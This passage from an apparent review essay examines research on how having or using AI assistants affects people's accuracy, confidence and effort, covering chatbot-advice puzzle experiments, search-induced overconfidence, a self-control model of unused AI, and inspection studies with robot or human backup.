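Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the related problem of how often people accept an AI's wrong answer when they could have worked out the right one. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

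In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77 per cent among people with the chatbot and 65 per cent among those working alone.

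Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how common it is, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then heard the same from the chatbot would count as having followed it. The drop of about 14 percentage points compared with people working alone is a better measure of the harm. This is less of a problem in the film study, since few people would think of a crocodile on the bow of a pirate ship without help.

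The puzzles also differ from the film questions because people often feel sure of a puzzle's tempting answer, while someone who has forgotten the colour of a turtle usually knows they have forgotten. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. In the film study, people could say "I don't know", but they took wrong advice even on questions where they would otherwise often have said so.

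People seem to check for mistakes more when they have an incentive to. In the third puzzle experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people who got neither money nor feedback. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Feedback may have been important, since it gave people direct evidence that the chatbot was unreliable.

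These experiments give slightly more evidence than the film study about people who leave an available AI alone. In the second experiment, everyone had the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles, and 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never. Without time pressure, these infrequent users got 51.5 per cent right, compared with 46.9 per cent for all participants on the one puzzle without the chatbot, but the difference was not significant. The results were also similar under a 30-second time limit and in the third experiment.

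This is weak evidence that an unused chatbot does no harm. The people who rarely used it did so by choice, and they trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking more than the others. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a sizeable difference. The baseline was a single puzzle done by people who had the chatbot for all the other puzzles, so it could not show any lasting effect of having the chatbot during the session.

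The first experiment had a proper control group, and its averages allow a rough estimate of how well people did on the puzzles they didn't ask the chatbot about. When the chatbot was set to be right, people consulted it on 54.4 per cent of the puzzles and followed it on 92.7 per cent of those. Assuming they were right whenever they followed it and wrong whenever they didn't, they got about 45 per cent of the remaining puzzles right, almost the same as people working alone. But if they mostly asked about the puzzles they found hard, they should have done better than that on the rest, so having the chatbot available could have slightly lowered their accuracy.

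## Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

In the film and puzzle experiments, people became more confident after reading an AI's answers, perhaps because they trusted the AI. People could also mistake what an AI can tell them for what they know themselves. The student reading about gene editing might feel that she understands how Cas9 finds the right place to cut, when she only has a tool that could explain it. If so, she may stop reading too early or go into an exam less prepared than she thinks.

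A person might feel that a chatbot's knowledge is her own just from having the chatbot, or only after asking it questions. Most experiments have tested whether the feeling arises after people look things up, usually with a search engine.

### Knowledge that somebody else has

The experiments closest to testing the effect of an unconsulted source did not involve a computer tool. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) asked people to read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source. The descriptions said either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that they did not understand it yet, but never explained how it worked. People then rated their own understanding of it from 1 to 7.

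Participants rated their own understanding as low, but slightly higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon. In the second experiment, some descriptions said that scientists understood it but couldn't share their knowledge because it was a government secret. The averages below come from Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) and a later study of Chinese students, *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* (Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, 2020).

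| | Experts understand it | Experts understand it, but it is secret | No information about experts | Experts don't understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and Rabb, experiment 1 (69 people) | 2.42 | | | 1.79 |
| Sloman and Rabb, experiment 2 (106 people) | 1.93 | 1.77 | | 1.63 |
| Sloman and Rabb, experiment 4 (257 people) | 2.10 | | | 1.90 |
| Fullerton and colleagues, science | 2.73 | | 2.67 | 2.49 |
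| Fullerton and colleagues, economics | 2.95 | | 2.78 | 2.59 |

Nobody in these experiments consulted anything, so the experiments test the effect of knowledge that is merely available. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge raises our sense of understanding only when we can access it. That conclusion depends on the condition in which the knowledge was secret, and the evidence there is weak. The average for secret knowledge was almost exactly halfway between the other two, 0.16 points below accessible knowledge and 0.14 above no knowledge. These averages would also fit two small effects, one from knowing that somebody understands the phenomenon and one from having access to that knowledge.

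The third experiment, with 244 people, tested two other explanations. People might claim to understand something because it would be embarrassing not to, or they might be rating how understandable it is rather than how well they understand it. If either were true, the effect of the scientists' understanding should depend on whether the phenomenon is supposed to be easy or hard. Sloman and Rabb told some people that phenomena of this kind were easy and others that they were hard, and the effect stayed the same. In the fourth experiment, they reminded people that a description is not an explanation, and a difference of 0.2 points remained.

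A more serious problem is that the original experiments had no neutral condition. Without one, they could not show whether people rated their own understanding higher because they were told that experts understood a phenomenon, or lower because they were told that experts did not. Fullerton and colleagues added descriptions that left out whether experts understood the phenomenon. They expected these to get the same ratings as phenomena that experts did not understand, but the ratings were significantly higher, and not significantly different from those for phenomena that experts understood.

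The overall effect was also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it varied between phenomena. People rated their understanding of the glowing rock higher if experts understood it (3.30 against 2.59), but they rated their understanding of helium rain lower (2.38 against 2.67). Participants answered faster than Fullerton and colleagues had hoped, and the main analysis covered only about two thirds of the original 322.

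*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* gives stronger evidence of the effect's direction. In three experiments with 1,080 people in total, participants rated their own understanding lower when told that experts did not understand something, but being told that experts did understand it made no difference compared with being told nothing. The pattern was the same for invented phenomena and public policy proposals.

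This might mean that people assume by default that somebody understands most things, which already raises their ratings a little. Another explanation is that people who hear that a phenomenon baffles scientists reasonably conclude that they don't understand it either. In either case, the student gains nothing by learning that experts understand gene editing, because she assumed so before she had a chatbot. The chatbot changes how easily she can access their knowledge, and the only one of these experiments that varied access found a difference of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

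### Searching for one thing and feeling informed about another

The evidence that searching inflates people's opinion of their knowledge begins with nine experiments that Fisher, Goddu and Keil published in 2015. In the basic version, some people searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Then everyone rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although they had looked up nothing on those subjects.

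In further experiments, the searchers still rated themselves higher when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. The difference was therefore not just a confident mood from reading good explanations. The searchers did not rate themselves higher on questions that the internet could not help with, so searching had not raised their opinion of themselves in general.

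People may also have taken the question to include what they could look up, in which case the higher ratings would not be a mistake. Fisher and his colleagues tried to rule this out by showing people pictures of brains with different amounts of activity and asking which would look most like their own while they answered the questions. People who had searched chose more active brains, as if they expected to find the answers in their own heads.

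The oddest results came from failed searches. Some people searched for answers that were not online, and others used a search engine set up to return no results. Both groups still rated their knowledge of unrelated subjects higher than people who had not searched did. Since they had found no answers, they can't have been mistaking those answers for their own knowledge. Perhaps searching reminds people how much they could find out, and they fail to separate that from what they know.

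If that is right, availability plays a part, because the ratings were about subjects that nobody had looked up. But the experiments varied whether people searched, not whether they had internet access. The comparison groups were also online and could have used a search engine if they had ignored the instructions, but this access was not enough to raise their ratings to the searchers' level.

In 2021, Stephanie Pieschl tested whether the effect spreads to unrelated subjects and found no evidence that it does. She randomly assigned 184 people to have the internet or not in each of two phases, which used different questions. People with the internet wrote better answers but overestimated how good those answers were by more than people without it. However, having the internet in the first phase made no difference to how people judged themselves in the second. With about 92 people on each side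 of that comparison, the study could have missed a small effect, but it does not support the central claim of the 2015 paper.

Pieschl's study improved on the earlier ones by marking people's answers. Higher self-ratings are a mistake only if people don't know more, and Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and his colleagues had not measured what people knew.

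Mattes and Pieschl then tried to replicate the overestimation result within a single task. They gave 166 people up to fifteen minutes to explain, for example, why Swiss cheese has holes. Each person answered one question with the internet and one without. Before and after writing, participants rated their confidence in giving a good answer on a seven-point scale, and two independent raters marked the answers. Before writing, people overestimated themselves by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences were small (d = 0.19 and 0.16) and significant only in one-tailed tests.

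When they gave the ratings before writing, most people had the internet available but had not yet searched it. (Screen recordings of half the sample showed that seven people had started early, and the researchers excluded them.) The extra confidence came from expecting help, so it is an effect of availability. But people were rating an answer they would write with the internet's help, so their confidence doesn't show that they mistook the internet's knowledge for their own.

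It may not even show much overconfidence. When people saw the marking scheme before rating themselves on two further questions, those with the internet rated their answers fairly accurately on average. Without the scheme, people may have set themselves a lower standard than the raters did. For example, someone who thinks two good sentences are enough to answer a question about Swiss cheese might find them online and rate the answer highly, while a rater who wanted a full account of the mechanism would give it a low mark.

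Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, had more success repeating the comparison between searching and reading. In four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The results suggested that this was due to the list of search hits people see before they open a page, rather than pictures and other extra material on the web pages.

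A long list of relevant search results is a curious cause of confidence, since people leave most of the pages unread. The list may suggest that the topic is well understood and easy to learn about, or it may give people a rough preview that helps them follow the explanation. These two possibilities would have different consequences for AI. A chatbot that answers directly shows no list, so it may not produce this kind of confidence.

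### Feeling cleverer after using Google

Cognitive self-esteem is how highly people rate their own mental abilities. Ward, who also led the original brain drain study, developed a questionnaire that measures it separately for thinking, memory and finding information. The magazine The Psychologist gives as examples "I am smart", "I have a better memory than most people" and a statement about knowing where to look for answers one doesn't have. Someone who has just used Google successfully has good reason to agree more strongly with the last statement, but not with the other two.

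Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, on their own or with Google. Afterwards, those who had used Google rated themselves higher on all three parts of a questionnaire. They also predicted higher scores on a later test they would take without it.

The people with Google in these experiments looked up the answers, so the experiments tested the effect of using Google rather than just having it available. The results could also have an explanation in which nobody confuses Google with their own memory. Answering ten hard questions alone is humbling, while people with Google get through them easily and never find out how many they knew. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a hard quiz alone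 made people lower their ratings of their own knowledge, memory and intelligence. So part of the gap between Ward's groups could come from the quiz lowering the self-ratings of the people without Google.

One of Ward's experiments avoids this problem by comparing two ways of looking up answers. People were more likely to think they had known an answer themselves if they found it through a Google search than if they followed a link to a Wikipedia page. This is direct evidence that people can confuse what they found with what they knew. Ward thinks a quick search feels so much like remembering that people lose track of where the answer came from.

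Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, dealt with the humbling effect of the quiz differently. In their second study, 266 people first answered fifteen trivia questions unaided, so everyone had the same chance to discover what they didn't know. Then one group searched for the answers, another read a list of correct answers that they were told came from the web, and a third did neither. Everyone rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the cognitive self-esteem questionnaire and predicted how they would do on a similar quiz without a search engine.

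| | Searched for the answers | Only read the answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3.91 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Memory | 3.70 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| Finding information | 4.28 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Predicted score without a search engine | 67% | 65% | 64% |

People who searched rated their memory about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other groups did. But they did not rate their thinking higher than people who had done neither, and the groups' predicted scores on the next quiz did not differ significantly. If searchers had mistaken the web's knowledge for their own, they should have predicted higher scores, so their higher memory ratings are a little hard to explain.

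The people who only read the answers rated their thinking lower than the other two groups did, perhaps because a list of correct answers makes mistakes obvious. The searchers presumably discovered their mistakes too, but they had also succeeded in finding the answers.

The study shows that searching has effects that reading does not, but it can't show what happens to people who could search and don't. Flanagin and Lew describe the first two groups as having access to web-based information and the third as lacking it. However, the first two groups both consulted the web, since they read the answers, and the third took part online and was simply given no further instructions.

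A 2015 study by Ferguson, McLean and Risko offers the clearest comparison of people with and without internet access, and it gives no sign that people mistake the internet's knowledge for their own before they use it. If anything, access made people feel less knowledgeable before they looked up an answer. Grdić found the reverse with psychology students, so the question is open, though the 2015 study is the better evidence.

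### Ease, speed and committing to an answer

Many researchers explain the inflated ratings by fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. People often know an answer well when it comes to mind quickly, so they use ease as a clue to what they know. A search engine can make an answer come just as easily, which leads them to overestimate their knowledge. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi report an experiment in which easier searching made people more confident in their own knowledge.

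Flanagin and Lew describe two earlier findings that fit this account. People who searched on their own phones or laptops had higher cognitive self-esteem than people who searched on a laboratory's devices, presumably because their own were more familiar. The faster people found trivia answers, the better they expected to remember them in a later test. The second finding is weaker evidence, because some answers, such as short or already half-familiar ones, can be both quick to find and easy to remember.

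In their first study, Flanagin and Lew tried to vary fluency directly. They had 178 people look up the answers to fifteen trivia questions. One group searched at once, another had to think about each question for six seconds before searching, and the third had to answer all the questions from memory before searching. If fluency were the whole explanation, people who searched at once should have been the most confident, followed by those who paused to think.

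Instead, those two groups gave almost identical predictions, expecting to get 73 per cent right on a similar quiz without a search engine. The people who had answered from memory expected 62 per cent, and they also rated their thinking lower and the questions harder. Having to commit to an answer therefore made people less confident, while a short delay had little effect.

This suggests that people are overconfident partly because they lack information about what they know. Someone who looks everything up never learns which answers she would have got right, and if she only thinks for a few seconds first, she can still feel that she more or less knew the answer. If she writes down "Brazil" and then finds that the answer is Peru, she can't tell herself that she knew it all along. The same would presumably apply to a student who writes down her own explanation of gene editing before asking a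 chatbot for one.

People can also have good reasons to rate themselves higher after seeing information. In a third study, Flanagin and Lew asked 472 people to compare their performance on the unaided quiz with other people's. The best performers usually underestimate themselves in such comparisons, but seeing web-based answers counteracted this. Flanagin and Lew discuss the result as part of the confusion between internal and external knowledge, but people who do well on a quiz and then see the correct answers have learned that they did well.

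### From search engines to AI

Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue in *The LLM Fallacy* that AI should make people more likely to mistake available knowledge for their own, because chatbots write fluently and don't show how they produce their answers, so people can easily take the result for their own competence. The paper offers a theory and some illustrative cases, but no experiment.

In the experiments in *Mind or Machine?*, people who got information by talking to a digital agent did not show the rise in cognitive self-esteem that follows the use of a search engine. In a second experiment, an agent with human features seemed to lower people's cognitive self-esteem, compared with a less human agent or with thinking alone. People may find it easier to remember that an answer came from elsewhere when the source seems like another person. Transactive memory is supposed to work this way, with people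 usually recognizing that the knowledge they rely on is someone else's.

These experiments varied how people searched, so they also test the effects of using a tool rather than just having it available. It is also unclear how far they apply to current assistants. A chatbot with a name and a voice resembles the agents in the experiments, but a tool that finishes sentences inside a student's essay has no obvious identity, and the student could easily forget which half of a sentence she wrote.

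*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people judge work they have done with ChatGPT. In the first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test, with ChatGPT beside the problems on the screen. They got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they got about 17 right.

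People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, although they might have been expected to know better when ChatGPT was likely to be wrong. The second study had 452 participants, including a new comparison group without AI, and paid people for accurate estimates of their scores. The overestimation remained, so carelessness was probably not the cause.

This is good evidence about using an assistant, but not about having one and leaving it unused, because participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about every problem before they could answer. The overestimate also need not mean that participants mistook ChatGPT's knowledge for their own. They were estimating a score achieved with ChatGPT's help, and someone who knows that ChatGPT did most of the work will still guess too high if she thinks it is nearly always right. The film study found the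 same kind of misplaced trust.

To test whether having an assistant available inflates people's view of their own knowledge, an experiment would have to measure that view before anyone consults the assistant. For example, experimenters could tell a random third of students that they will have a chatbot for a later task, tell another third that they will not, and tell the rest nothing about it. All the students would then read a chapter without a chatbot. The third group is necessary because, in the experiments on scientists' knowledge, a difference that looked like a rise turned out to be a fall.

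After reading, all the students would predict their score on a test taken from memory, and then take it. The prediction question would make clear that they couldn't use the chatbot on the test. It would also help to ask them about something a chatbot can't help with, such as how well they remember a conversation from last week. If students who expected a chatbot rated themselves higher on that too, they would just be in a more confident mood.

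The test score is as important as the prediction, because overconfidence can grow when people predict higher scores or when they score lower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student who expects no chatbot predicts 70 per cent and scores 65, while one who expects a chatbot predicts 70 and scores 55. The second student rates her knowledge no higher than the first does, but she overestimates herself by 15 points instead of 5 because she has studied less and not noticed the difference.

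Something similar happened in Park and colleagues' word-list experiment. People did not mistake the contents of the list they had expected to keep for their own knowledge, but they underestimated how much less they had learned.

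## How an unused option can still lower effort

People who expect to have a record save effort because they plan to use it. It is harder to explain why someone who decides against using an AI tool would work differently from someone who never had it. Economists have a standard argument that having the tool can't harm her, because an extra option doesn't reduce the value of her other options and she can ignore it if using it would make her worse off.

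The argument assumes that A and B stay the same when C becomes available. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) analyses what happens if A and B change. Resisting temptation requires self-control, which takes effort, and a chatbot that could finish the work in a minute may tempt even someone who never opens it. Working without the chatbot could then be harder when it is available than when it isn't.

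### A model of costly self-control

The model describes a junior researcher who chooses one project each period. A successful short project yields 1 immediately. A successful long project yields more than 1, but only in the next period. While her skill is low, she often fails on her own and succeeds more often if she lets the AI do the work. Once her skill is high, she always succeeds on her own.

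She learns by doing. If she works alone while her skill is low, she can have high skill from the next period on, but if she hands the project to the AI, her skill stays low. She can't use the AI just for hints. The value of a project to her in one period is

today's reward − α × (best reward available today − today's reward from the chosen project)² + discounted future reward

The rewards are averages that allow for the chance of failure. The middle term is the difficulty of self-control. It depends on α, which measures how hard she finds it to give up immediate reward, and on the square of the amount she gives up, so giving up twice as much is four times as hard.

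These numbers are invented, but the formulas come from the paper. Suppose that while her skill is low, she succeeds 40 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with AI. The reward from a successful long project, discounted for the delay, is worth 1.5 to her today, and α is 0.8.

| Low skill | Without AI available | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.272 |
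| Long project, alone | 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.472 | 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.088 |
| Short project, with AI | | 0.8 |
| Long project, with AI | | 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.688 |

Without AI, the best immediate reward she can get is 0.4, from doing the short project alone. The long project means giving that up, a loss of 0.128, but it is still worth more than the short one (0.472 against 0.400).

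With AI available, the best immediate reward is 0.8, from letting the AI do the short project. Both projects now require self-control if she does them herself. Her chances of success on her own have not changed, but the short project is now worth 0.272 and the long one 0.088, so she will choose the short project if she works alone.

Whether she works alone depends on future rewards. With high skill, she gets 1 from a short project and 1.5 − 0.8 × 1² = 0.7 from a long one, so she does short projects and gets 1 in every period. Suppose her discount factor is 0.8, so a reward in the next period counts 0.8 times as much as the same reward today. In her overall average, the present then has a weight of 0.2 and all later periods together have a weight of 0.8.

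- Without AI available, she does the long project alone and then has high skill, which is worth 0.2 × 0.472 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.894.
- With AI available but unused, she does the short project alone and then has high skill, which is worth 0.2 × 0.272 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.854.
- If she uses the AI in every period, her skill stays low and she gets 0.8.

She is right not to use the AI, since 0.854 is more than 0.8. But she is worse off than if the AI had never existed, and she has given up the long project.

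The student with the chapter on gene editing may face a similar choice. She could work through the hardest explanation, which will help her in an exam, or make neat notes on the easy parts, which feels like immediate progress. If a chatbot could produce better notes in seconds, she might refuse to use it and still settle for the easy parts, because working through the hard explanation now feels like too much of a sacrifice.

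In the example, the researcher ends up with high skill either way, because any unaided project teaches her enough. By switching to a short project, she produces less valuable work but loses no skill. If long projects taught more than short ones, as Fudenberg and Levine allow in a more general version of the model, the switch could also slow her learning.

### Four effects on skill and ambition

Fudenberg and Levine call the switch between unaided projects "reversal". It is one of four effects AI can have in the model. The researcher uses the AI in two of the four.

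| Effect | Without AI available | With AI available | Does she use the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | Does the long project alone | Lets the AI do the long project | Yes |
| Discouragement | Does the long project alone | Lets the AI do the short project | Yes |
| Reversal | Does the long project alone | Does the short project alone | No |
| Encouragement | Stays at low skill | Acquires high skill | No |

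Blowing off and discouragement happen when she cares little about the future. If her discount factor in the example were 0.7 and the long project's reward were still worth 1.5 today, working alone with AI available would be worth 0.3 × 0.272 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.782. Letting the AI do short projects would be worth 0.8, so she would do that and never learn. Without AI, she would have learned and averaged 0.842, so the tool leaves her worse off even though she chooses to use it.

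Encouragement is the surprising one, because an unused AI increases skill. It can happen because skill makes short projects more tempting. Someone who always succeeds at them gives up more immediate reward when she works on a long one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the long project's reward is worth 5, α is also 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without AI, the researcher gets 0.4 × 5 − 5 × 0.4² = 1.2 from long projects while her skill is low. With high skill she would get only 1, because resisting the short project would use up the whole value of the long one. She therefore chooses to stay at low skill.

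This arrangement breaks down when AI becomes available, because working only on long projects now requires her to resist the AI's quick reward. The best she can get at low skill by using the AI is 0.8. One unpleasant period of unaided work followed by high skill is worth 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.86, so she learns, but her average has fallen from 1.2 to 0.86. Fudenberg and Levine stress that encouragement makes the researcher worse off, since she learns only because staying at low skill has become less attractive. Encouragement also requires the long project's discounted reward to be very large, above 3.75 for the success rates used here.

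Several assumptions limit how far these results apply. Fudenberg and Levine assume that AI helps low-skilled people and that high-skilled people do better without it. This does not fit tasks on which AI already outperforms experts, where the researcher would gain less from becoming skilled. In the basic model, they also assume that her skill lasts as long as she wants to keep it.

In a more general version of the model, skill can fade, and even a very patient person with no self-control problem may prefer to keep using AI. Suppose that unaided work leads to high skill in the next period only half the time, whatever her current skill. Over many periods she would succeed about 70 per cent of the time without AI, halfway between 40 per cent at low skill and 100 per cent at high skill. If the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, she does better by using it and never learning.

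### What would show that temptation is the cause

Reversal depends on the difficulty of self-control growing faster than the temptation. In an older model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the difficulty rises only in proportion to the reward given up. A tempting option then makes all the other options worse by the same amount, so their order can't change.

Suppose the cost is 0.4 times the reward given up and the other numbers are the same as in the main example. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.40 and the long one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.44. With AI available, the short project is worth 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the long one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.28. Both lose 0.16, so the long project is still ahead by 0.04. With the squared cost, the short project lost 0.128 but the long one lost 0.384, because someone on the long project was already giving up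 some immediate reward and finds it harder to give up more.

So an unused AI can make a person worse off under either assumption, but it changes how she works without it only if the cost of resisting it grows faster than the temptation. If people would pay to block their own access to a chatbot, that would suggest resisting it is costly, but it would not show which assumption is right, since both predict it.

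An experiment could separate these two possibilities by asking people to choose between an easy task that pays today and a hard one that pays more next week. A random half could also choose to have an AI do the easy task, which would earn them more today than doing it themselves. This option would need a later penalty large enough that hardly anyone takes it, because otherwise the people choosing between the other two tasks would be a self-selected group. If the cost of self-control is proportional to the temptation, the share choosing the hard task should be the same in both groups. If the cost grows faster than the temptation, the AI option should lead some people to choose the easy task instead of the hard one.

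Such a shift could have other causes. For example, people might decide that a skill is not worth practising when they see that an AI has it. The experimenters could test for this by having some people make a binding choice a day in advance, when there is no immediate reward to resist. The shift should largely disappear in this group if temptation is the cause, but remain if people have lost interest in the skill.

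Fudenberg and Levine report no experiment of their own. They cite research on self-control problems with social media and Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. This research makes it plausible that AI is tempting, but it is mostly about people who gave in. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found lower persistence mainly among people who had got direct answers from the AI. It is still an open question whether resisting an assistant leads people to choose easier work.

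### Leaving mistakes for a machine to catch

An unused tool could also lower effort without tempting anyone. People may be less careful if they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. This resembles the study-effort rule, because careful work makes a difference only where the backup fails. If a machine catches 95 per cent of defects, an inspector's extra care matters for only one defect in twenty. She may then reasonably relax a little, provided she is right about how good the machine is.

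Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. It is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what, when team members duplicate each other's work, and when a person's partner is good at the task. All of these conditions can apply when a person works with a machine.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for social loafing in a simulated factory inspection. The 42 students in the analysis spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student had looked at and for how long.

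One group worked alone while a robot arm supposedly inspected other boards nearby. The other group believed they were checking boards after the robot, and they saw a red mark on every defect it had found. The robot did not inspect anything, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The robot seemed to find all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but to miss 5 out of 24 in the last quarter.

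Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working with the robot. The difference is fairly large (d is about 0.7, based on the published averages), but the evidence for it is not strong, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.06.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered, how long they searched or how much effort they thought they had made. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. The researchers did not measure attention, so they infer the loss of effort from the missed defects.

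Another possible explanation is that people often overlook targets that rarely appear, a well-known finding that a later paper, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), describes. Students working alone had to find 96 defects themselves, while students with the robot had only five unmarked ones to find, all near the end. They may have missed more of them because they had little practice and had stopped expecting any, even if they were trying just as hard.

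The experiment doesn't test the effect of an unused backup, because students saw the robot's marks. Even an unmarked board gave them information, since it meant the robot had found nothing there.

### Checking facts beside a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured effort with AI on a much larger scale. They asked people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o, adjusted so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true. People earned 35 cents for each correct judgment and could increase their chance of winning another $20 by giving accurate probabilities.

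In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance. That comparison probably overstates the AI's influence on effort, because the statements the AI was confident about also seem to have been slightly easier for people.

The second stage removed this problem by showing the AI's estimate for some statements and hiding it for others, at random.

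| | Estimate hidden | Estimate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Said they used outside sources | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the Google link | 42% | 37% |
| Judged correctly | 69% | 72% |

Seeing the estimate therefore reduced effort by about 10 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters who got more precise AI assessments reduced their effort by nearly 40 per cent.

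The reduction depended on the AI's estimate. When the AI rated a statement more than 75 per cent likely to be true, showing the estimate saved people about 7 seconds. When the estimate was between 25 and 75 per cent, it saved them only about 1 second, which was not significant, although they used outside sources slightly less often. If just having an AI available had made people lazy, their effort should have fallen about as much when its estimate was uncertain.

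Saving effort was mostly sensible here, since people were right more often with the AI's estimate than without it. When the AI was confident, they would have been even more accurate if they had copied it, but they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the quality of people's own information, excluding what they learned from the AI, and found that the drop in effort hardly affected it overall. The clearest loss was for statements the AI rated very likely to be false, where people's chance of being right from their own information alone fell by 2.7 percentage points.

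A better AI might reduce effort on more statements. Agarwal and colleagues gave a sample of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with access to web search. It judged 86 per cent of them correctly, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4o, and gave uncertain estimates much less often. They did not test how people respond to the newer model's estimates.

These results concern people who read the AI's output, as in the robot experiment. When the estimate was hidden, people knew only what share of all the statements were true. They had no reason to expect an AI to correct their mistakes afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether people work less carefully when they expect an AI to check their answers.

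### Knowing about a backup without seeing its work

Cymek's 2024 experiments did separate the two, but with human partners. In the first, 60 people searched images resembling mammograms for a rotated letter E hidden among similar Fs. Some worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors who would search the same images without seeing each other's marks. They also believed that only the pair's joint result would count. The computers were not actually connected, so nobody could benefit from a partner's work.

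Knowing about the second person did not make people try less. Inspectors in supposed pairs searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about as much of the images. On average, people working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, while those in the first position of a pair found 4.5 and those in the second found 4.1. These differences were not significant.

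In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see marks from the first inspection and spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did. They found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so the shorter search did no obvious harm.

Cymek describes similar results from an earlier study with Dietrich Manzey, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing other tasks. Second inspectors checked much less when they saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not when the ratings were hidden. First inspectors did not check less, even though they knew someone would check after them. In a separate study of images of copper parts, people who expected a second inspection also did no worse than people who worked alone.

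The first inspector is in nearly the same position as a student who writes an essay knowing that an AI will check it afterwards. These experiments give no sign that knowing about a later check is enough to make people careless. But the mammogram experiments had only about 20 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect large effects but not small ones. People may also work harder in a laboratory because they assume that someone is watching.

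A machine might affect people's effort differently from a human partner. A student may try hard to avoid leaving embarrassing mistakes for a colleague to find, but not mind if a chatbot finds them. Linda Onnasch and a co-author expected a similar difference in a 2020 experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe. People packed cotton balls into gift bags, first alone and then with a human or robot partner who filled the same collection box. With a robot, they packed as many bags as they did alone and made no more mistakes, but tended to report less effort. The robot contributed to a shared total but did not catch anyone's mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully people work when a machine will check what they did. A direct test would repeat the mammogram experiment with an AI as the second inspector and keep its marks hidden.

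## Trials that give people access to an AI assistant

The experiments on lists and human partners can isolate what people do when they merely expect help, but few of them involve AI. Trials that give people a real AI assistant usually report only the effect of having access to it. Their evidence about availability depends largely on participants who had the assistant but did not use it.

### Fractions with an assistant in the sidebar

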